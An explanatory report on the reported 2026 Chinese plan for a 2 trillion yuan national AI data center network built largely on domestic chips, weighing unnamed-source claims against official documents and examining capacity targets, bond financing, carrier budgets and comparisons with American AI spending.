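# China's $295 billion plan for a national AI data center network built on domestic chips

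## What is the plan reported in June 2026?

In June 2026, unnamed people told reporters that China's government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of connected AI data centers. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on June 9, is the fullest account. No Chinese official confirmed the plan that day.

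The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was drafting the blueprint with other agencies that Bloomberg did not name. State firms such as the telecom carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centers and keep them connected. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, which would leave the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD with little to sell. The plan would link scattered facilities across the country into one network by 2028, which would help Beijing spread AI through health care, transport and city management. Most of the money would come from government borrowing and state funds, and the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan including the power grid.

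The plan is part of the Six Networks, a set of infrastructure projects, from water and electricity to computing, that Beijing announced earlier in 2026. One of Bloomberg's sources described the data centers as a key part of the program. Bloomberg compared the 2 trillion yuan with the $725 billion that Meta, Microsoft and other American companies were setting aside for AI in 2026 alone. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Chinese data centers cost less to build and the Chinese figure excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

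### What an AI data center contains

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. The computers, called servers, sit in racks supported by transformers, backup batteries, cooling equipment and fiber-optic links. An AI data center has the same parts in different proportions. A rack of ordinary servers draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts of electricity, while a rack packed with the newest AI chips can draw more than 100 and often needs liquid cooling instead of air cooling. This demand for power helps explain why planners would tie the electricity grid to a computing project. The servers usually cost more than the building and everything else in it, and the AI chips are their most expensive part.

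An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. These models consist mostly of parameters, numbers that set how strongly each piece of the input affects the output. To process one token, which is a word or part of a word, the computer multiplies by every parameter in use and adds up the results, so it performs about two operations per parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations for each token. An AI chip has thousands of small units that multiply and add at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few dozen streams of instructions at once. Designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of very fast memory, right beside the chip so that parameters arrive quickly enough to keep these units busy. Nvidia's H200 is an AI chip, and so are the processors in Huawei's Ascend series.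 The Ascend is a domestic chip in the sense that a Chinese company designed it, regardless of where it was made.

Data centers use these chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly running an enormous amount of text or other data through it, measuring the errors and adjusting the parameters. Inference runs the finished model for its users. Training is harder on the hardware because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one slow link or failed chip can hold up all the others. Inference is easier to divide because users' questions are independent of each other, so an operator can send them to different machines or even different cities.

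The distinction between training and inference matters for a network that would rely on domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (2026) reports that officials steered DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, toward Huawei hardware for training, but the company went back to Nvidia. The same article treats Chinese chips as adequate for inference. One company's experience doesn't establish how good the chips are, but it suggests that a data center that serves chatbot users well may be poorly suited to training new models.

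Engineers measure the capacity of all this in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second (10^18), and Chinese statistics also use P, a thousandth of that. An H200 performs just under 1 P at 16-bit precision (FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits), so 1 EFLOPS is about a thousand H200s. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out the corrections. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The job needs

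6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations,

which 1 EFLOPS of chips would finish in 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks, if every chip ran at its full rated speed. None does. At 40% of the rated speed, a respectable figure for a large training run, the job takes nearly six months.

EFLOPS figures are comparable only if they use the same numerical precision, since many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. China's official count, called intelligent computing capacity, uses 16-bit numbers (FP16). EFLOPS measures the rate that equipment could reach, so an idle data center adds as much to the national total as a busy one.

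### The agencies, the carriers and the five-year plan

The NDRC descends from the commission that ran China's command economy in the 1950s. It still drafts the country's development plans, and it also approves large investment projects and sets some energy prices, so it influences nearly everything a data center needs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and industry, including chipmaking. Bloomberg did not name MIIT among the drafters, though it supervises the firms that would operate the network. The Ministry of Finance issues the government's bonds.

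China's central government controls the country's three large telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. They own the long-distance fiber that links Chinese cities, and they also run data centers and cloud businesses, so the government could use the same companies to build computing sites and connect them.

A five-year plan is the document in which China's leadership sets its goals for the economy and society. The first began in 1953, and the current one, the 15th, covers 2026 to 2030. Most of its goals are broad, and it is not a budget. Ministries and provinces then write narrower plans to carry it out. For example, the big data industry plan for 2021 to 2025, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites the 14th Five-Year Plan as its basis and sets out tasks for the period. The 15th Five-Year Plan already included the idea of a nationwide computing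 network when Bloomberg published its story. Bloomberg's sources described a narrower plan for that network, with a sum of money, operators and a quota for suppliers.

### What is on record and what comes from unnamed people

Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named because the matter was private. Bloomberg attributed some points to only some of these sources and gave no source for other points.

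| Point in the Bloomberg story | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| About 2 trillion yuan over five years | No attribution where the figure first appears; unnamed people explain how Beijing would raise it and what it leaves out |
| The NDRC and other agencies are drafting a blueprint | Unnamed people |
| State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom operate most sites | One unnamed person |
| The data centers belong to the Six Networks | One unnamed person |
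| At least 80% of technology from Chinese suppliers | Unnamed people |
| At least 5 trillion yuan with the power grid | Unnamed people |
| Scattered facilities connected by 2028 | No attribution |
| More AI in health care, transport and city management | No attribution; Bloomberg presents it as an existing aim of the government |
| A nationwide computing network as a national goal | The 15th Five-Year Plan, a public document |

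Only one person described the operating model. The sources also said that discussions were at an early stage and that details could change, including the sum and the 80%. Bloomberg asked the NDRC, the Ministry of Finance and the two carriers for comment, and none responded. Reuters contacted the NDRC and the carriers the same day and got no immediate answer. Chinese agencies normally don't respond to such requests, so their silence is not evidence for or against the report.

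The amount of coverage adds little confirmation, because Reuters and the technology press retold the Bloomberg story, credited it, and claimed no sources of their own inside the discussions. Some retellings also made its claims stronger. According to Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026), China was "committing" the $295 billion, although the plan was a draft under early discussion. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* turned a quota for technology in general into a quota for chips in its headline, although the article's text has the wording right.

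Some independent evidence supports the general direction of the story. Reuters reported in 2025 that government guidance required new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Bloomberg noted that in May 2026 nine domestic AI chips passed a security review by a Chinese technology-security agency, which opened the way to wider use in sensitive sectors. In September, *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, described a nationwide computing network as a cornerstone of the country's future infrastructure. Beijing clearly wants the network and wants Chinese hardware in it, but the 2 trillion yuan budget and the 80% quota need separate confirmation.

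Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work alongside the big data centers that Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies run. These companies might rent out spare capacity through the network, only connect to it, or stay largely apart. Charlie Dai, a Forrester analyst quoted by Bloomberg, expected a unified network to pool fragmented regional resources and give businesses wider access to powerful computers, though he did not claim to know the draft plan.

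### Five years of spending, and a connection date of 2028

The reported plan has two time frames, which many retellings merge. The spending would run over "the next five years", while 2028 is the date for connecting scattered facilities into one network. Tom's Hardware put a "projected 2028 timeline" in its headline and suggested that it could run into the limits of Chinese chip production, although the article gives 2028 only as the date for linking the sites. The Decoder reported the two time frames separately.

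Building a data center requires land, power and many chips, while connecting an existing one requires fiber, software that can send a customer's job to a distant machine, and a way to bill for it. Engineers could finish a working network in 2028 and keep adding new sites for years.

The error has consequences for any estimate of what the plan demands. Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan comes to 400 billion a year. If China had to spend it all between mid-2026 and the end of 2028, the figure would be 800 billion a year, and chip factories would have to deliver at about twice the pace. Anyone who reads 2028 as the deadline for the whole program will find it far less feasible than the one Bloomberg described. (An even pace is only an assumption. Bloomberg gave no annual breakdown.)

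Bloomberg did not say exactly when the five years end. *China to invest about $295 billion in nationwide data center network* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, has "by 2030" in its headline, which would fit the 15th Five-Year Plan and may well be what the drafters mean. Counted from June 2026, however, the next five years end in mid-2031.

### The first reaction

Investors responded within hours. Before the US stock market opened on June 9, shares of GDS rose as much as 12% and shares of Vnet 17%, Bloomberg reported. Both companies run data centers in China and trade in New York. Bamboo Works' company news page, *DayOne*, describes GDS as China's largest independent data center operator. A week earlier, GDS had said it would spend 30 billion to 50 billion yuan on new facilities over three years. Vnet rents out space and equipment to smaller clients, and, according to Morningstar's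 *VNET Group Inc*, its customers also include the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

Bloomberg's story about the plan and a note from the bank Goldman Sachs probably both contributed to the jump. Goldman had just named cloud and data center companies as its favorite part of the sector for the second half of 2026, with GDS and Vnet among its main recommendations. 金融界's *高盛：云端与数据中心子行业仍为下半年最看好领域* (2026), a Chinese financial portal's summary of that note, appeared at 3:10 a.m. New York time, before early trading in US shares began. GMT8 Press' *VNET Group, Inc. Sponsored ADR (VNET.US) rose more than 7%*, apparently from the same Tuesday, attributed gains of more than 7% in both stocks to Goldman and did not mention Bloomberg. The early peaks of 12% and 17% came after Bloomberg's story, though early trading is thin and prices in it swing easily.

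It is also unclear why these two companies would gain from a network that state carriers would mostly operate. Dai thought "every ecosystem player" would benefit. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, called the newsroom's report "unconfirmed" in a note that accompanied Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), a later version of the story. He expected the economy as a whole to benefit more than private companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, and Huawei and other domestic infrastructure suppliers to gain most. Semafor's *China's $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) cited a China technology expert who warned that supply was already outrunning demand, with some Chinese data centers underused and hundreds of projects reportedly canceled.

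A day after the story, Trivium China objected in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that in January 2025 Chinese officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years.

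## Has Beijing adopted the plan?

Beijing has adopted part of the plan. A national computing network is official policy, and since 2025 the government has publicly aimed to connect some of China's computing capacity by 2028. But none of the main documents Beijing had published by late October 2026 includes the 80% domestic share or a state budget of 2 trillion yuan.

Chinese government statements vary in how official they are. Besides issuing the five-year plan and the narrower plans that follow from it, officials give figures at press briefings. They usually prepare these figures in advance, but the figures don't oblige a province or a telecom carrier to do anything.

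### Four years of documents before the story

The network grew out of East Data, West Computing, a project the NDRC and three other agencies launched in February 2022. Most demand for computing comes from eastern China's rich cities, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. The agencies therefore chose eight regions as computing hubs and planned ten data center clusters in them. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) still lists eight hubs and ten clusters, along with three newer zones that coordinate data centers with the power supply.

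In December 2023 the NDRC and other agencies issued an opinion, a document that guides lower levels of government, on speeding up a "national integrated computing network". The 2022 project had been mainly about where to build, and the opinion put more weight on making the sites work as one system. It also set goals for the end of 2025. The hubs would host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity, and new data centers there would get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. (This 80% has no connection with the one for domestic technology.)

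The 2 trillion yuan figure first appeared with the National Data Infrastructure Construction Guidelines, which the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration issued jointly. At the launch, according to Trivium China, officials projected that the buildout would drive about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. The Jiangsu data bureau's *江苏省数据基础设施发展报告（2025年）* (2026), a provincial report on data infrastructure, dates the guidelines to December 2024, while Trivium gives January 2025. The agencies probably finished the text in December and presented it in January. The guidelines were meant to create a national market for data, so they covered data centers as well as systems for finding, exchanging and protecting data that belongs to different organizations.

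The 2028 date comes from MIIT's 2025 action plan for computing interconnection. Under the plan, China should have common technical standards and rules, national and regional platforms, and connections between its leading providers' public computing resources by 2026. By 2028, it should have "basically" achieved standardized interconnection of public computing nationwide. "Public computing" seems to mean capacity that operators offer to outside customers, which would exclude a company's private clusters. The ministry described the effort as market-led and government-promoted. It asked those involved to improve funding and other support but named no sum.

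In the same action plan, MIIT encouraged the telecom carriers to add bandwidth, improve their dedicated networks for computing and build a trial version of the "computing internet". A single source told Bloomberg that state carriers would keep the data centers connected and operate most of the sites. The action plan supports only the first claim.

In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee included the network in its recommendations for the next five-year plan, and the legislature approved the final plan in March 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan outline calls for a national computing network, better monitoring and scheduling of capacity, and a study of "ultra-large-scale" AI computing clusters. It also calls for computing facilities to be built and run on market principles, with government purchases of computing services as one way to meet demand. The outline mentions developing a "self-controllable"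 hardware and software ecosystem. "Self-controllable" is the usual Chinese term for technology that foreigners cannot cut off.

The computing passages contain no investment total, no 2028 deadline and no domestic share. The outline does set numerical targets in other areas, such as increasing research spending by more than 7% a year and cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 17%. It also calls for building infrastructure "moderately" ahead of demand and avoiding wasteful investment. This tone is more cautious than Bloomberg's description of the draft as Beijing's most aggressive effort so far to lay a foundation for AI.

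### The Six Networks

In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, named the Six Networks as a priority. The program covers water, the power grid, computing, next-generation communications, underground urban pipes and logistics. According to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026), this is the first time China has put its biggest infrastructure projects under one program, and China aims to complete it by 2030.

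According to a July feature in a Chinese newspaper, inclusion raised computing from a supporting facility for one industry to basic infrastructure on par with water and electricity. Planners could now treat a data center and its power line as parts of the same program. The higher status may also make land, permits and credit easier to get, though the Politburo's decision did not include a budget for computing.

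Ministries followed quickly. *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the national data regulator's work plan for the year, released on May 19, included faster construction of the network. Three days later the NDRC held a press briefing that bears directly on the June story. Xu Weina's *NDRC: Advancing Major Project Construction* (2026), a People's Daily Online report, quotes the commission's spokesperson, Li Chao, as saying it would quickly issue plans and implementation programs for the major infrastructure networks, with annual goals.

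Eighteen days before Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was drafting a blueprint, the NDRC had said publicly that it was preparing such plans. The draft Bloomberg's sources described is probably the computing part of this work, or an early version of it, although no official has linked the two. At the same briefing, Li gave investment figures for two of the six networks, more than 5 trillion yuan for the power grid and about 5 trillion for underground pipes. Xu's report has no figure for computing.

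### Official statements since June

The NDRC held its next monthly briefing on June 18, nine days after the story. Li said "market forces" would play the decisive role in building the computing network, while the NDRC and other agencies would coordinate and provide policy guidance. China.com.cn, a state news site, reported the remarks without mentioning 2 trillion yuan or a quota for domestic suppliers.

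This wording is weak evidence against Bloomberg's account, whose sources expected most of the money to come from government borrowing and state funds. The "decisive role" of the market has been a stock phrase in Party documents since 2013, and the Five-Year Plan outline applies it to the entire economy. The outline's specific instruction to build computing facilities on market lines is better evidence. Other accounts are consistent with it. Xinhua's Korean service wrote in August that companies make most of the investment in computing infrastructure, and The Straits Times expected the same for computing, power and communications.

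"Corporate" investment can also be state investment, because China's main telecom carriers are state-owned. Xinhua reported that one of them, China Mobile, spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. An official could describe this as market investment, while Bloomberg's source could describe the same facilities as state-run. The two accounts of who builds the network are therefore closer than they appear, but they still differ on who supplies the money.

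A much larger number appeared on July 31 in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily on a briefing by Jiang Yi, another NDRC spokesperson. According to the headline, the computing network will add 4 trillion yuan of direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Jiang described investment in the power grid and underground pipes as "planned", but attributed the 4 trillion for computing to estimates by unnamed institutions and said it would leave great room for private investors. The NDRC has thus repeated the figure without making it a government target.

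According to Liu, Jiang also said the NDRC was working with other agencies on a special plan or implementation program for each of the six networks. The commission had promised such plans in May, and at the end of July it was still talking about working out the details.

Three further statements came in the autumn, and none of them was the dedicated plan:

- On September 7 MIIT issued its five-year plan for the information and communications industry. It set a target for national AI computing capacity in 2030 and called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more AI chips. A summary by the state broadcaster CCTV also lists stronger efforts to adapt to domestic computing chips, without a percentage.
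- In September the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed computing infrastructure at an executive meeting. Economic Information Daily, a newspaper under Xinhua, reported that the cabinet wanted a sensible layout and orderly construction, closer links between computing and electricity, and a better match of supply with demand. It also wanted to support companies in pooling resources.
- On October 23 the financial news outlet Yicai reported a five-year informatization plan from the Party commission in charge of cybersecurity and digital policy. The plan calls for faster construction of the national computing network and for joint development of computing, electricity and communications. Yicai's summary gives no budget or supplier quota.

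These statements are strong evidence that China's top leaders support the network, but they come from bodies with different responsibilities. MIIT could set a capacity target in its own industry plan, while a program that combined a budget, a list of operators and a supplier quota would need several agencies to agree.

### The capacity count and the target for 2030

Li said at the June briefing that China had 1,882 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026. China.com.cn reports that this was 2.5 times the level a year earlier. By June, capacity had reached 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year, according to Economic Information Daily. MIIT's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS.

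The target is about 4.5 times the June figure. If China reaches it at the end of 2030, capacity will have grown by an average of

(9,800 / 2,185)^(1/4.5) − 1 ≈ 40% a year.

That is far below the recent 177%, but meeting the target would still require China to add capacity faster than it did in spring 2026. It would have to add 7,615 EFLOPS in four and a half years, or about 1,700 a year. Between March and June 2026 it added 303, a pace of about 1,200 a year. The quarterly figure is rough because the NDRC announced the March total, while the June total came out at an industry conference, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same facilities.

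MIIT's target of 9,800 EFLOPS is also the clearest official measure of the buildout's size, but it can't be used to confirm the 2 trillion yuan in the draft. Bloomberg's report gives no computing capacity, and converting the money into EFLOPS would require the price of each EFLOPS and the share that private companies will build. The target is a national total, so it presumably includes the private data centers that the 2 trillion yuan leaves out.

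### How much of the story was old news?

Trivium, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, called the report "a scoop that isn't" because of the earlier projection. It also called the program's roughly $60 billion a year "peanuts" beside the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies would invest in 2026.

Trivium has a good case on the number. The amount and time span match the earlier projection, and the National Data Administration and MIIT are both close to the network. Bloomberg wrote that the "latest investment goal" had not been reported before and did not mention that projection, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that the 2 trillion yuan figure was new to the public.

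The two figures match but may measure different things. In January 2025, officials projected how much investment data infrastructure would attract from all sources, including private companies. In June 2026, unnamed people described money for data centers that the government would mainly raise itself, with private firms such as Alibaba excluded. The periods also differ by about a year and a half. If the sources were right, Beijing had turned a forecast into something much closer to a budget, which would be an important change. But they may have repeated the earlier official estimate. The matching figures make this plausible, though no public evidence settles it.

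The 2028 date had a clearer precedent in MIIT's action plan, though MIIT's target covers only public computing. Bloomberg's version is broader, since Bloomberg mentions connecting scattered data facilities in the context of private companies' hubs. The network itself had been a national goal since at least 2023.

Trivium's "old news" argument is fair for the size of the headline figure and the idea of the network, but wrong for the supplier quota, which would matter most to Nvidia and AMD. The January 2025 projection doesn't cover who would operate the data centers, how much the state would borrow or what share of the technology would be Chinese. Trivium repeats the 80% quota in its summary of the report but gives no earlier source for it.

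### The search for the 80% share

The full text of MIIT's 2025 action plan contains no quota for domestic chips, though MIIT does ask developers to support new chip architectures and find ways to train one model on a mix of different chips, which would help Chinese suppliers. The computing passages of the Five-Year Plan, the accounts of the NDRC briefings and CCTV's summary of the September plan also contain no percentage for domestic chips.

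Official language has nonetheless moved toward domestic chips. In March, the Five-Year Plan referred in general terms to a self-controllable ecosystem. In May, Xu reported Li as saying that the government was guiding Chinese AI models to adapt more to domestic computing chips. MIIT wrote a similar instruction into a formal industry plan in September. Officials have also started to point to working examples. Liu reported that Jiang cited 60,000 domestic AI chips in operation at a national supercomputing site in Zhengzhou. "Adapting" to these chips means making software run well on them, which a developer can do while still buying from Nvidia.

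The absence of a published quota is only weak evidence that none exists. Chinese regulators often give purchasing instructions privately, and Reuters also relied on unnamed sources when it reported the 2025 guidance requiring domestic AI chips in new state-funded data centers. An 80% rule could exist in a draft or in private instructions. So far, the only sources for that number are the people who spoke to Bloomberg, and the public documents support only a general move toward domestic chips.

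### Where each part of the report stands

| Reported element | Position as of late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A connected national computing network | Official policy, in the Five-Year Plan and the Six Networks |
| Connection by 2028 | Official target for public computing; no public basis for including private data centers |
| A blueprint drafted by the NDRC and other agencies | The NDRC has confirmed that it is preparing a plan or program for each network, but not the reported contents |
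| About 2 trillion yuan over five years | Officials projected this total in January 2025; the NDRC has since cited an outside estimate of 4 trillion. As a state budget, it rests on unnamed sources |
| Funding mainly from government debt and state funds | Unnamed sources; in tension with the official emphasis on corporate investment |
| State carriers operate most data centers | One unnamed source; MIIT has given carriers a public role in connecting sites |
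| At least 80% of technology from Chinese suppliers | Unnamed sources only |
| At least 5 trillion yuan with the power grid | Unnamed sources; the NDRC gives more than 5 trillion for the grid alone |

Officials now cite 4 trillion yuan for computing instead of 2 trillion, but this doesn't mean that Beijing doubled the plan. The newer estimate covers direct investment in the whole network and may include private money, whereas the reported plan excludes spending by private firms. Both figures could be accurate, with the state program making up about half of the total.

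## How much will be spent, and who pays?

The state program that Bloomberg reported would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years, while all investment in China's computing network, public and private, may reach 4 trillion by 2030. Government debt could cover most of the smaller sum while companies pay most of the larger one, so the competing accounts of who pays conflict less than they seem to. It is unclear where the state would find 400 billion yuan a year, which is more than the combined annual capital spending of the three big telecom carriers and half of what China's ultra-long special bonds provide each year for all major projects.

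### Four totals that measure different things

| Five-year total | At 6.78 yuan per dollar | Who counted | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | $295 billion | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Data centers and faster communications links, without spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent | Draft spending plan |
| At least 5 trillion yuan | $737 billion | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | The same, plus power grid work | Projection |
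| 4 trillion yuan | $590 billion | Unnamed institutions, cited by the NDRC | New direct investment in the computing network, mostly by companies | Forecast |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | $560 billion | MIIT | Information infrastructure of all kinds, built by telecom carriers and larger internet companies | Target |

Bloomberg's $295 billion figure uses a rate of 6.78 yuan per dollar. Other outlets converted at the rate of the day. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) converts 4 trillion yuan to $589.2 billion, a rate of about 6.79, and EHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) converts 3.8 trillion yuan to $566 billion, a rate of about 6.71. This small difference in rates makes the gap between the two totals look about a fifth smaller in dollars than it is.

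Only the 2 trillion yuan resembles a budget. Besides chips and buildings, it would pay for faster communications infrastructure, which Bloomberg counts among the AI facilities. Subtracting it from Bloomberg's 5 trillion total leaves at least 3 trillion for the power grid. The NDRC's grid figure, more than 5 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, also covers storage, renewable power and recovery from disasters, according to the newspaper Securities Times. Bloomberg's sources may have counted only the grid work that serves data centers. Adding the two 5 trillion figures would probably count much of the same grid spending twice.

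MIIT's 3.8 trillion covers all information infrastructure, including 5G and fiber, so it should be larger than the 4 trillion for computing alone. It is probably smaller because it counts fewer investors. According to a note under MIIT's table of targets, the figure includes data from telecom carriers and from internet companies above a certain size, which would leave out local governments and manufacturers that build their own data centers. The 4 trillion may also be based on a broader definition of computing. Yu Xiaoyu, a researcher at a state institute, said in a July newspaper feature that building the computing network includes energy supply and applications in industry, as well as data centers and the links between them. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because the NDRC did not name the institutions behind the estimate or describe their method.

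MIIT's 3.8 trillion yuan total is barely larger than the 3.7 trillion for the previous five years, yet the ministry wants computing capacity to grow about sixfold in the new period, from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS. It must expect companies to move money from phone networks to computing, or computing power to become much cheaper, and probably both. The ministry won't spend the 3.8 trillion itself. Its plan encourages banks and other financial institutions to support the industry but contains no budget.

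### From government bonds to private capital

According to Bloomberg, the money would come from government borrowing, including ultra-long special government bonds, and from state funds that invest in strategic industries, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg gave no percentages for these sources.

A government bond is a loan that investors make to the state. The Ministry of Finance sells the bond, pays interest at regular intervals and repays the full amount at the end. An ultra-long bond usually runs for more than ten years. If it is also "special", the government borrows for a stated purpose and leaves the debt out of its headline budget deficit. Xinhua's *China launches 2026 ultra-long special treasury bond issuance* (2026) reports that the first two ultra-long special bonds of 2026 run for 20 and 30 years at fixed interest rates. If a 30-year bond for 100 billion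 yuan carried 2% interest, the ministry would pay 2 billion yuan a year and return the 100 billion in year 30.

Banks and brokers in the ministry's underwriting group bid for the bonds at auction, which sets the interest rate, and individuals can buy them at bank counters or online. He Jueyuan's *两类特别国债“开闸” 本周首发1190亿* (2026) reports 23 sales on the ministry's schedule between April 24 and October 16. The NDRC then chooses projects and distributes the money. In April it allotted 216.8 billion yuan to 336 projects, an average of about 645 million each, according to Xinhua's *China allocates second batch of ultra-long special treasury bonds for key projects* (2026). The fields included AI, urban pipes and transport along the Yangtze.

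The government planned 1.3 trillion yuan of these bonds for 2026, the same as in 2025. Wang (2026), in *China's treasury bonds to fund major national projects*, gives the division:

- 800 billion yuan for major national strategies and security
- 250 billion for consumer trade-ins
- 200 billion for equipment upgrades
- 50 billion for a new fund that combines public money with bank finance

*China's Special Treasury Bond Issuance to Drop to USD232 Billion This Year* (Chen, 2026) gives a larger total of 1.6 trillion yuan, which includes 300 billion yuan of ordinary special bonds to strengthen the capital of big state banks. That 300 billion does not pay for data centers, though banks with more capital can lend more.

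Data centers would mostly compete for the 800 billion yuan. If the bonds paid for only half of the reported plan, they would have to provide 200 billion yuan a year, a quarter of that pool. Beijing would have to sell more bonds or give less to railways, pipes and other projects, and either choice would appear in the annual budget. The 2026 total includes no increase that would make room for such a program.

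Long-term bonds are also an awkward way to pay for AI chips. Buildings, power lines and fiber cables can stay in use for decades, but operators often replace AI chips after about five years. A government that bought chips with 30-year bonds would still be paying interest long after the chips had gone out of use. It would make more sense to use the bonds for buildings, power lines and cables, and to pay for servers with shorter loans or the operators' own cash. Bloomberg's sources did not describe any such division.

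Unlike bondholders, state investment funds usually buy a share of a company or project. The company owes no fixed interest, and the fund earns money only if the business pays dividends or the fund can sell its stake. China already invests this way in chip factories and suppliers through a national fund known as the Big Fund. Bloomberg did not name the funds that would take part in the data center plan.

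Banks lend against the income a data center is expected to earn from its customers. Alternatively, a leasing company buys the servers and rents them to the operator. Either way, the operator owes regular payments even if it has few customers, so idle data centers are a risk for banks too.

Private capital, such as the money behind GDS's three-year building plan, comes from companies' own profits, shareholders and lenders who expect a market return. Announced totals can far exceed committed money. A large AI computing project in Langfang, near Beijing, has an expected investment of 26.2 billion yuan, but its first phase accounts for only 3 billion, Economic Information Daily reported in September.

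### Government debt or company money?

When Jiang Yi of the NDRC cited the 4 trillion yuan in July, Jiang said so much private money was expected because companies make most of the investment in computing. The commission promised planning guidance and help with land, energy and other inputs. Jiang did not mention special bonds for the computing network.

Both accounts can be true if they refer to different totals. Suppose the 2 trillion yuan is part of the 4 trillion, and bonds and state funds pay for 70% of the 2 trillion. The state would then provide 1.4 trillion yuan, or 35% of all the investment, and companies and banks would provide the other 65%. That would fit both what Bloomberg's sources said about the state program and what Jiang said about the whole. The accounts conflict only if Jiang's remark also applies to the state program, and Jiang did not say whether it does.

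Current practice is closer to the NDRC's account. China Mobile, the largest carrier, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it expects to pay for its 2026 capital spending mainly with cash from its own operations. The report is weaker evidence about later years, because it was published in spring, before any new state program could have changed the carrier's finances.

### What the carriers and banks have committed

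All three carriers planned to cut their total capital spending in 2026 while putting more of it into computing. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as buildings, cables and servers.

| Carrier | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Share for computing | Amount for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 136.6 billion yuan | 26% in the first half | About 35 billion, if that share holds |
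| China Telecom | 73 billion yuan | 35% | About 26 billion |
| China Unicom | About 50 billion yuan | Over 35% | At least 17.5 billion |
| Together | About 260 billion yuan | About 30% | About 78 billion |

The China Telecom figures come from Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). China Unicom's total is calculated from its 2025 spending of 54.2 billion yuan and the cut of nearly 8% reported in Caixin's *China Unicom Slashes Spending, Pivots Harder to AI* (2026), and its computing share comes from Tomás's *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending*. The China Mobile amount is estimated from its half-year spending. The carriers may also define "computing" differently, so the sum of 78 billion yuan (about $11.5 billion) is approximate.

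It is about a fifth of the 400 billion yuan a year in the reported plan. Even if the carriers put their entire capital budgets into data centers, they would fall 140 billion yuan short. If state firms are to operate most of the sites, as one of Bloomberg's sources said, somebody else has to pay for much of the construction. This makes the reported reliance on government debt more plausible. It also means that the carriers had not yet budgeted for a program of this size.

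Those budgets date from March, a month before the Politburo made the Six Networks a priority. China Telecom planned to raise its computing investment by 26% over the year, but the newspaper Securities Daily reports that it rose 97% in the first half. China Unicom (2026) reported an increase of more than 80%. The carriers may have spent early, or they may be on track to exceed their plans. Their capital budgets also exclude some computing spending, because China Mobile rents part of its capacity and rent is an operating cost.

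The carriers have some room to spend more, though less than their size suggests. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of 53.9 billion yuan for the first half. The interim dividend takes 54.4 billion, so to build much faster the company would have to cut dividends, use its savings or borrow. Borrowing would be easy, because its liabilities were only 33% of its assets at the end of 2025. China Telecom had free cash flow of 28.9 billion yuan in the same half-year. But profits fell at all three carriers, and their minority shareholders may not welcome a building program that earns little.

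Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank and not the central bank, has also promised at least 300 billion yuan of "comprehensive" financial support for computing between 2026 and 2030, or an average of at least 60 billion yuan a year, according to Economic Information Daily. The bank will provide it with partners in insurance, investment, asset management and leasing, and the support is meant to reach at least 100 major AI computing centers. The money is for companies throughout the computing supply chain, so some may go to equipment makers, and the package may include insurance and share purchases as well as loans. The total can't simply be added to the carriers' budgets, partly because a data center that a carrier built with a loan from the bank would be counted twice.

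### The comparison with American companies

The plan averages 400 billion yuan (about $59 billion) a year. For American spending in 2026, Bloomberg used a figure of $725 billion and Trivium China used $760 billion. The latest company forecasts are similar. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion for four firms: Amazon ($220 billion), Google ($195 billion to $205 billion), Microsoft ($170 billion) and Meta ($135 billion to $145 billion).

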